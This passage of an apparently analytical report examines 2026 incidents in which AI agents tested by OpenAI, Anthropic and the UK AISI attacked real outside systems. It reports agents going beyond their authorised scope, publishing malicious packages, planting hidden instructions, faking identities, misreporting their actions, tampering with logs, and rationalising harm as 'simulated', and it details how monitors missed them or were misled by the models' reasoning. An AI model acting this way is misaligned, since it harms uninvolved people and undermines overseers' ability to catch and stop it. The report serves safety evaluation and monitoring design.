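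Both findings can be true. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a more capable model could score higher without being more willing to try. Still, a rate more than four times Sol's is hard to reconcile with a general improvement in staying within scope. Astra may have improved mostly on ordinary work, where OpenAI has far more examples to train on.

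News emerged on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests misreported what it had done.

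The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This improvement may help to explain why it sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools and services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it remains difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. The July agents had the same combination of strengths and faults, although OpenAI has not shown that the cause was the same.

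Shelving the model reflects well on OpenAI's release decisions, since its tests found the problem before customers did. But it also raises doubts about the training remedies. So does a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent that OpenAI was training offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this was a different model, so the problem was not confined to GPT-6.1 Astra.

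Engadget reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI therefore seems to think the fault arose in the later stages of training, or at least that it can be corrected there. The correction will depend on the same kind of grading that rewarded an agent for taking over a machine to change the time on a post.

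## Did the models know the targets were real?

In July, Anthropic defended its models by saying they had honestly mistaken real targets for simulated ones. The defence has some merit, because a model that refused to attack any realistic target would be useless in a hacking exercise.

The defence works only if the model reasonably believed it was in a simulation and would have stopped if it had believed otherwise. It isn't enough that the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

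### Which models can use this defence

The defence doesn't fit OpenAI's agents. METR found that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users. When Anthropic questioned the model at different points in the recorded run, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. When asked what the system was, its most common answer, given 47% of the time, was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

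The remaining models are Anthropic's internal research model and Mythos 5. The research model used roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) investigating where it was. Some evidence, such as genuine security certificates, suggested that it was on the real internet. But a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast, which helped lead it to conclude that it was in a replica.

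Mythos 5 never ran a systematic check of this kind during the package attack. Realistic protection against automated sign-ups gave it early doubts about publishing to PyPI, but they lasted for only one action. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise. Five times, it responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way, although it was not considering anything harmful at those moments.

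The defence is weaker in the UK test because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the open internet. In August, AISI still did not know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Whether they had good grounds

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system by showing the results of its commands, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model that had no information about the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only 1% of them that way during the incident. The research model recognised 31% of the evidence as real during its long deliberation, compared with 66% for fresh copies.

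Part of these gaps is reasonable. Anthropic had told the original models that they were offline, so they had reason to treat realistic results as simulated, as a pilot in a flight simulator does with instrument readings. A fresh copy that sees one result in isolation lacks that background, so it should be more willing to call the result real.

Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge the risk as the package attack went on, which is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the record of the attack at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though it had kept seeing more evidence that the internet was real.

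Later the figure jumped back to about 40%, just after a compaction. In a compaction, the software replaces the record of a long run, which has grown too big for the model to handle, with a summary that serves as the model's memory of its work. A summary adds no new evidence about the outside world, so the jump suggests that the answers depended heavily on what was in the model's memory. They also depended a little on the audience, as Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

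Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 and other models whether the maintainer of the GitHub project was real, and listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. The most common, which appeared in 90% of responses, was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise. Many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the project's subject matched the theme of the exercise, although Mythos 5 had found the project by searching for that theme. Some arguments were circular. For example, models claimed that the maintainer must be simulated because no responsible designer would make players attack a stranger, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise.

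All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which is part of AISI's evidence for motivated reasoning. A merely careless reasoner should sometimes make mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. However, the researchers knew the maintainer was real when they listed the bad arguments, and people notice flaws in an argument more easily when they know its conclusion is wrong.

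### How a replay experiment works

A model's answer to a question may not reflect what drove its behaviour. A replay experiment tests the behaviour more directly. The researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, give it to the model as its own history and let the model carry on. They do this many times, because the same model can respond differently to the same history, and count how often the behaviour they are studying occurs. Then they change one detail of the history and repeat the process. If the count changes, the detail probably made a difference. A second AI model invents the results of any commands, so nothing reaches the real internet.

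Anthropic used this method to replay the moment when its research model recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking. In replays of up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real name with a made-up one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. Recognising a real company therefore caused the model to stop, but it seldom recognised one unprompted.

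The 5.5% figure doesn't show how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945^10). But if a model that continues once is likely to continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Replays have other weaknesses. The model starts with a record of what has already happened, so it may continue an attack partly because that record shows it attacking. The invented results may look fake. Researchers also rely on AI models to classify thousands of outcomes, too many for people to check. The difference between two versions of the same replay is therefore more trustworthy than the percentage from either version alone.

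### Whether the belief mattered

Mythos 5 does not seem to have attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, since evidence that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing its malicious package, and added realistic details to what it had just seen. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added details.

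The model behaved differently when told outright that its target was real. In replays where the researchers added a line saying that the machine it was contacting was on the public internet and not a replica, it never went on to publish the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead, which suggests that it preferred a target that wasn't real.

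Mythos 5 therefore seems to have treated any remaining chance of a simulation as permission to continue. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was still going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. Anthropic challenged it in the same way whenever it had admitted some possibility of harm. It withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Even if 5% was its honest estimate, its belief that the target was probably simulated did not justify continuing, because a one-in-twenty chance of releasing malware to the public is far too high a risk to take to win an exercise.

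Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It acted against the website in 69% of unedited replays and in 67% of those with an added record showing that the company had existed for years. The similar rates make sense because the model already thought the company was real. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the site. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

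This supports Opus 4.7's claim that it thought it had permission, but the model had barely considered the matter. In its reasoning, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether that covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. Its mistake was honest, but it could have recognised it by asking itself one more question.

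The research model would apparently have stopped if it had been told it could. In replays from the moment its target disappeared, Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it gave up within four turns every time. When Anthropic instead gave it unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, without that instruction, it left the real targets alone but always began looking for simulated ones. A model that has to keep looking for a legitimate target will probably mistake a real system for one eventually.

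Anthropic also tried to compare what the models wrote with their internal activity, using tools that turn this activity into short descriptions. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, 44 (19%) came with an internal signal that the environment was real. This would be the most direct evidence that the model knew, but these tools can describe things that aren't there, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

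### Before and after an attack begins

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the attempt to plant malicious code in a GitHub project. The analyses at first appear to disagree about whether Mythos 5 would heed what it was told.

Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, but in only 13% when researchers edited its notes to say that its actions could harm real people, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in just 2% of replays, and in only 5% when it had explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers.

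Järviniemi and colleagues started their replays later, when Mythos 5 had already posted a fake bug report containing hidden instructions and was about to submit its malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary that served as the model's memory, including that the developers were real people unrelated to the exercise, and that attacking them would have real consequences and was out of scope. The model then had up to 50 turns to continue. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in each of 25 replays. AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing, so the model may not have delivered malicious code each time.

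The results fit together once they are arranged by when the model received the information.

| Attack | Stage | What the researchers added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package (Anthropic) | Before it committed | Signs of a real system | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as it did without them |
| Malicious package (Anthropic) | Before it published | A flat statement that the machine was on the public internet | Never published by the original route |
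| GitHub project (Anthropic, from Infobae) | Before the attack | A warning about harm to real people | Began in 13% of replays, down from 83% |
| GitHub project (Anthropic, from Infobae) | During the attack | Proof that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% of replays, up from 2% |
| GitHub project (Järviniemi and colleagues) | During the attack | 16 clarifications | Continued in all 25 replays |
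| GitHub project (Järviniemi and colleagues) | During the attack | The clarifications and an order not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 replays |

A clear warning usually worked before the attack and almost never worked during it. AISI's result of no stops in 25 replays is compatible with Anthropic's 5%, because a model that stopped 5% of the time would still go 25 replays without stopping about 28% of the time (0.95^25). The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams, since the two teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings.

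Anthropic calls the effect "momentum". According to Infobae, the company found that the model's own progress notes convinced it that its approach was already established as sound. In the UK test, for example, the notes referred to the real developers as "personas", so each new stretch of the run began with that mistake recorded as fact. AISI replaced this wording with neutral terms in all its replays and Mythos 5 still continued, so the label can't be the whole explanation. The edited notes still listed next steps for the attack, and Mythos 5 followed that plan despite also finding a statement that it would hurt strangers.

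An order stopped the models much more often than information did. In AISI's replays, an explicit order not to attack stopped the model in 22 of 25 cases. In Anthropic's replays of the package attack, a reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. That drop is hard to reconcile with AISI's result, in which the order held in most cases for up to 50 turns. This may be because AISI's order was part of the model's summary of the whole job, while Anthropic's earlier reminder was followed by several turns in which the model had already carried on despite it.

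The three exceptions are still worrying. AISI points out that testers would normally put such an order in the instructions rather than in a summary, where a model might give it less weight. But the order was in capital letters, and nothing in the summary permitted the attack.

### Answering correctly and attacking anyway

Järviniemi and colleagues also interrupted copies of Mythos 5 at the same point and asked whether continuing would harm a real person. After about four clarifications, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope. As the number of clarifications rose, its answers became more accurate, but it attacked just as often.

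Six of the seven models in this comparison attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. They were Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behaviour.

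According to Infobae's headline, the model continued even though it knew it was causing harm. This goes beyond what the experiment showed, because the copies that answered the question about harm were not the ones that carried out the attack. The question itself makes a model consider harm, which it may never do while working on its own. Among the models that attacked, explicit reasoning about whether real people or systems might get hurt appeared in only 11–57% of runs, depending on the model.

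The models had the information they needed to recognise the harm, but often didn't use it. This is less sinister than deliberate cruelty, but no safer for the developer being targeted. It also makes a model's good answers to ethics questions poor evidence of what it will do 30 hours into a difficult task. AISI suspects that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to answering questions than to long tasks, but lacks the information about the training to check.

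In some cases a model mentioned the danger but carried on. AISI quotes Mythos 5 noting that a real user was active in a public discussion where it planned to leave hidden instructions, then concluding that the discussion was presumably staged. The model treated one participant as real and the others as part of the exercise, depending on which of them it needed to attack.

AISI found the same drift that Anthropic saw in the package attack. It questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had another AI model check whether new evidence could justify the change. In 18 replays, it judged that what Mythos 5 had seen pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged the evidence neutral in 6 replays and in favour of a link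 in 1.

### Whether newer models are better or just recognise the test

Both organisations built simulated exercises to see how other models behave from the start of a task. Anthropic used capture-the-flag tasks that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and counted any severely harmful act, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios that began with a summary of failed attempts, and counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

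| Model | Severely harmful act (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 does worst in both tests, and the newer Claude models do much better. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Mythos 5's rate is about two and a half times Mythos 5.1's in Anthropic's exercise and 200 times in AISI's. Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, and the AI model running its exercise was trying to provoke them.

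A low rate can also have causes other than restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack in AISI's scenarios, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the two newer OpenAI models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a more capable model with the same tendencies might have found a way past the obstacles.

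Anthropic has some evidence that training made the difference. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic worried that the impossible tasks might make a model lazy. It released the more usable version, which it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of the model more of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, that copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

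Many of Anthropic's ordinary training tasks are also simulations, which may have taught its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Early in its training, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation in about 0.65% of a group of computer-use tasks, far more often than most of the other recent models Anthropic checked. In one case it paid with a colleague's credit card because it believed nothing was real. It was right, but the same habit is dangerous when the model is wrong. The rate fell to about 0.14% by late in training, so the rewards don't appear to have been strengthening the habit.

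The rival explanation is that newer models have learned to recognise when someone is testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of AISI's scenarios, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI found that this suspicion generally leads a model not to attack, and its reading of Opus 5.5's reasoning suggests this explains part of that model's clean record. If so, Opus 5.5 might behave worse in a real task that didn't look like a test.

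The extra practice tasks don't settle the question. A model rewarded for stopping on impossible training tasks may learn only to stop on similar tasks, and the simulated exercises closely resemble the training tasks.

Replays of the real incidents help a little, because most of what the model reads in them comes from a real event. Anthropic gave other models the records of three incidents up to just before the harmful step. Mythos 5.1 declined to take that step about 75–85% of the time, more often than the original models did. Opus 5 always declined in the package case but almost never in the research model's case. In AISI's replays of the GitHub attack, where the attack had already begun, both models frequently carried on. Models therefore seem to have improved more at declining to start an attack than at abandoning one. Anthropic's training experiment makes it likely that some of the improvement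 is real, but none of these results shows how much would remain if the models could not tell they were in a test.

GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32% is close to the 29.2% that AISI reported in September. Astra correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated in 89% of its runs, compared with 24% for Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested tends to behave better, but one that believes nothing is real may behave worse, so Astra's rate in a real environment could be well below 32%.

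Unlike Mythos 5, Astra had good grounds for believing it was in a simulation. Yet in 99% of its attacks it also reasoned about possible real-world harm, so it had considered that it might be wrong. The targets were outside its scope whether they were real or not. AISI therefore recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right as long as nobody reads the percentage as a forecast of how often the model would attack real people.

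A model that attacks whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake is safe only to the extent that it can tell when they are real. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of models believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. AISI is trying to make its simulations more convincing, and it left Astra out of its main replay results because the model so often recognized them as simulations. Testing on the real internet would avoid this problem but would put outsiders at risk again.

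## Would better monitoring have stopped the tests in time?

Monitoring prevents harm only if a system records a sign of trouble and a person or program recognises it. The warning then has to reach someone with the authority to end the run, who must do so before the agents do any damage.

Monitoring and response at OpenAI failed at a different point each time. An internal team saw the agents' message board in May, but six weeks later the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about it. In June an alert reached the on-call staff, who let the run continue. OpenAI reports no alert of its own during the July attack on Hugging Face. Axios says the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, and these faults need different fixes. A better detector might have helped OpenAI stop the July attack in time, but it would have added little in June, when the existing one worked.

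Anthropic had records of everything its models did, and it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time. But it says it generally reviewed only a sample of the records, after the runs had ended. Only six of the 141,006 runs in its first search attacked real organisations, and sampling is a poor way to find something that rare. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99^6), and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. The victims didn't raise the alarm either, and Anthropic says the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

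### How long each organisation took

The length of the delay depends on what counts as the first harmful action, and OpenAI's case has three candidates. On 26 May, agents used someone else's credentials to write a file to a Hugging Face repository, but this was during unrelated research work. At 08:30 UTC on 9 July, agents in the hacking tests broke into a Modal customer's sandbox. At 04:38 on 11 July, they first got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal credentials.

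The table counts the delay before detection from 9 July, the date of the first break-in at an outside organisation during the tests themselves. The delay would be almost 54 days if counted from 26 May, or a little over 8 days if counted from 11 July.

| Tests | First harmful action | Detection | Shutdown | Action to detection | Detection to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July tests | 9 July, 08:30 UTC | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Began 19 July, 17:37 UTC | 10 days 3½ hours | 5 hours 34 minutes |
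| Anthropic, first three cases | April (earliest case, day uncertain) | 24 July | Runs had already ended | About 12–16 weeks | Nothing left to stop |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January (day uncertain) | August (day uncertain) | Run had already ended | About 6–8 months | Nothing left to stop |
| AISI | 25 July (hour uncertain) | 28 July, morning | Within an hour of the alert | About 2–3½ days | Under 1 hour |

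The table is kind to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had ended the intrusion by itself six days before OpenAI's alert.

Anthropic was by far the slowest to find out, and it started looking only because OpenAI had announced its own incident. It then acted quickly, stopping all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found records suggesting that a model might have reached the internet. Stopping before it was sure had little downside for the company, which identified the three cases the next day.

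Of the three, only AISI interrupted an attack on outsiders while it was still going on. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, but the alert itself was partly luck. It came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI explains that the agent was using this network to get around restrictions on GitHub. Most of the worrying behaviour, such as the invented identities and the false review, took place on websites the agent was free to visit, so the alert might have come much later if GitHub had not restricted the agent. AISI accepts that a monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

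### Searching the old records

Anthropic relied on an AI agent for its first search of the records because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a group of runs that had also had internet access, including the one with the January break-in. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting records to share with METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also dates the discovery to August.

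The second search covered roughly 481 million records, about 3,400 times as many as the first, including ordinary evaluations, training runs and the logs of agents that other agents had started. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million records, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

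The second search provides much better evidence than the first, but Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the search, so finding them again was not a hard test. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and Anthropic's own tests show that one Claude model can persuade another to accept its excuses. Anthropic also found some smaller problems when it ran monitors over its recent internal evaluations. Models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none had compromised a system outside the sandbox.

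The January case was discovered because an outside investigator needed the records. Companies that have made only one quick search, or none, may well have cases they don't know about.

### Watching a test without blocking it

Testers switch off blocking classifiers because they can't measure how well a model can hack when its attempts are blocked. Anthropic later ran the classifiers that ship with three of its newer models over the records of its first three incidents. All of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every record, including many from before the model had reached the internet. A single flag is enough to end a session, so the tests could not have been run with these classifiers on.

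The same problem weakens one of OpenAI's reassurances. OpenAI writes that the systems it uses to block dangerous requests from customers would have flagged its agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. They no doubt would have, but they would presumably have flagged an honest solution too.

A monitor for a hacking test only has to detect whether the agent is attacking something outside the exercise. It can do this without interfering with the rest of the run, so testers can keep it on while leaving the blocking classifiers off. Of all the changes that could have reduced the harm in 2026, this seems the easiest to justify because it barely affects the measurement.

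The monitor does need to be told what the exercise permits, or it may allow actions that the exercise doesn't. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, checks each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones, but it is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. Applied to the records of the three incidents, it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be so low because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

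Anthropic now asks outside testers to run a monitor when they use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The monitor is given the scope of the exercise and follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Testers lose little by ending a run in which the agent is attacking a third party. Ending it changes the score, but the run is no longer measuring what they wanted to measure. A model might also behave differently if it suspects it is being monitored, although testers don't have to tell it, and customers' models are monitored too. This concern is more serious in training, where a model could learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging this.

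False alarms are a bigger practical difficulty. Suppose a monitor catches every dangerous run and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Across Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would raise about 1,410 false alarms and 6 real ones, so only one alert in 236 would be real. Someone who has dismissed 200 false alarms is quite likely to dismiss the next alert too. Anthropic has had a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty tasks, so the tasks stayed in use too long.

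Losing 1% of the runs in an evaluation does little harm, however, so it makes sense to let the monitor stop a run first and have a person look at it afterwards. The main drawback is that the lost runs may include some of the most inventive ones, which testers most want to see.

Ending the run is also much safer than blocking one action and letting the agent carry on. Suppose a monitor has an independent 66% chance of catching each harmful action. If it only blocks what it catches, an agent that makes three attempts will get at least one through 71% of the time (1 − 0.66^3). If the first catch ends the run, the agent will get past all three checks only 4% of the time (0.34^3).

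In practice, a monitor's chances of catching each step are not independent, because a monitor that misunderstands one step will probably misunderstand the next. When Anthropic replayed what happened after a block, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and auto mode blocked it again. Mythos 5 made fairly simple changes, so Anthropic expects auto mode would mostly have stopped it. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack. These were limited experiments, and a more determined agent might get past auto mode more often.

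### What OpenAI's later tests show

OpenAI makes three claims about what its current protections would have done in July. The most important is that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it worked this out, but the claim is believable. The agents had been online for more than three days before Hugging Face's servers disclosed any credentials, and they wrote openly about what they were doing. A monitor with only a 5% chance of noticing the problem in each agent's record would have had a 93% chance of noticing it in the record of at least one of the 53 agents that posted on the main board in its first three hours (1 − 0.95^53), if the records were independent. The records probably resembled one another, so the real chance was lower, but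 even a mediocre monitor could have noticed something.

OpenAI's claim of "more than a day" does not give an exact time. A page in the early hours of 10 July would fit the claim, but it would have come after the break-in at Modal's customer. A page would also not have ended the run by itself, as the June alert showed.

The second claim is more about instructions and the harness than about monitoring. In the ExploitGym test that OpenAI built after the attack, break-ins outside the task could be more than a hundred times rarer with the harness and instructions from Codex, OpenAI's programming product, than with the light, generic instructions it uses for research models.

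A cut of that size would have reduced the roughly 700 agents in the attack to about 7. Seven agents would have had far more trouble sustaining the attack, but one was enough to start it, because the agent that found the exposed Hugging Face credentials also uploaded the first malicious dataset. OpenAI says the rate "can" drop this far, which suggests that it doesn't always. OpenAI also changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

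For the third claim, OpenAI ran auto-review, which has a second model check risky actions, on records from the attack. In preliminary results, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI does not say how many records it used or how often the reviewer would have flagged legitimate hacking. The records also show only what the agents did when nothing blocked them. An agent whose first attempt failed might have given up or found a method that was harder to detect.

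All of these results are weaker evidence because OpenAI had already studied the July attack, and a monitor that finds an attack its designers know well may still miss the next one. Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much this matters. The monitors it built after its incidents to detect sandbox escapes catch them reliably. But another monitor, meant mainly to catch sabotage and also unusual recklessness, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried Anthropic most. A fairer test would use incidents the designers had never seen and report false alarms as well as catches.

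Some monitoring would very probably have detected the July attack before it reached Hugging Face. It is less certain that this would have happened early enough to protect everyone else, or that OpenAI's staff would have ended the run.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

The monitor that would have missed Mythos 5 works offline, so it reads records and does not intervene during a run. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

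Monitors should still use the reasoning, because the same monitor caught the internal research model mainly because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. Its actions alone did not trigger the monitor, perhaps because they gave little sign of whether any harm had occurred. The obvious solution is to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if either run flags a problem. That would have caught both cases, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

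Testers can also tell a monitor to disregard certain excuses, such as Mythos 5's bad arguments that a real software maintainer was part of AISI's exercise. A monitor that weighs these arguments may accept one. If it instead checks the target against the list of permitted systems, it doesn't have to decide whether the maintainer is real, since he was outside the exercise either way. This wouldn't have worked in Anthropic's own incidents, where nobody had written such a list.

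A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful plan. On the way to publishing its malicious package, Mythos 5 tried to open email accounts, looked for a phone number and registered with a website. None of these steps is alarming on its own, so a monitor would have to follow the whole sequence to detect where it was heading. OpenAI says its monitors now examine sequences of activity as well as individual actions and reasoning.

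In July, even one agent's full sequence of actions might not have been enough to reveal the attack, because the agents had divided up the work. An agent that used a credential from the message board might not have been the one that found it. A monitor that checks each record separately covers only part of such an attack. OpenAI plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as a reason to escalate.

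All monitoring of reasoning depends on models continuing to write down what they are thinking, which Anthropic cautions they don't always do. The July agents may have been easy to monitor because they made little effort to disguise their reasoning. If a developer rewarded or punished a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the model could learn to write something more acceptable without changing its behavior. Such training can happen by accident. Before its April overhaul of training, Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought. It has since added technical protections.

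Agents in OpenAI's tests also tried to tamper with records of what they had done, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

### Who can stop a run

OpenAI's new rules, published in August, deal mostly with what happens after a monitor flags something. OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and aims to extend it to all work in which a model has tools. It also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a concerning result.

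The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page people who can end the experiment, at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page within a short time, and the 30-minute notification was a target, not a guarantee.

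Pausing by default when in doubt is probably the most valuable of these changes. The staff who investigated the June alert knew too much about what the agents were doing to call it a false alarm, so under the new rule they should have paused the run. Someone still has to judge whether an alert is severe enough for the rule to apply, and strange network activity is easy to dismiss during a hacking test.

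The timings from 19 July give a rough idea of what the rule could achieve. The alert came at 12:03. If staff had received it within 30 minutes and paused the run within another 30, the agents would have stopped by 13:03, 1 hour 40 minutes before they read 956 of OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. This comparison slightly overstates the rule's benefit, because the 30-minute target applies to alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, and the alert that day came from an ordinary security tool.

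A response that takes an hour would be too slow to prevent some kinds of harm. On 11 July, the credentials from Hugging Face's servers were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure. Mythos 5's package was online for less than an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time. Only an automatic response is fast enough to stop the harmful step itself, but both cases had warning signs long before, so a slower process could still have worked if it had started when the preparations did.

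Anthropic has built a real-time monitor for its own evaluations. When a model aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits a test that should have no internet access, where almost any connection to the outside is a bad sign. Monitoring is harder in a test like AISI's, where the agent is allowed online and the monitor has to assess what it does there. AISI is introducing a monitor that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.

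OpenAI also plans to spell out who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify the people affected and approve a restart like the one on 7 July.

The authority to stop tests is of limited use if staff can't find everything they need to stop. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the family of internal research models was shut down. They later found another version of the model still in use, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt every run of a particular evaluation or type of agent across the company.

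## What should be in place before a test starts

Containment limits what an agent can reach from the start of a test, whether or not anyone is watching, while even a good monitor can act only after the agent has begun to misbehave. All the organisations whose tests went wrong in 2026 thought their containment was sufficient.

### The machine around the agent

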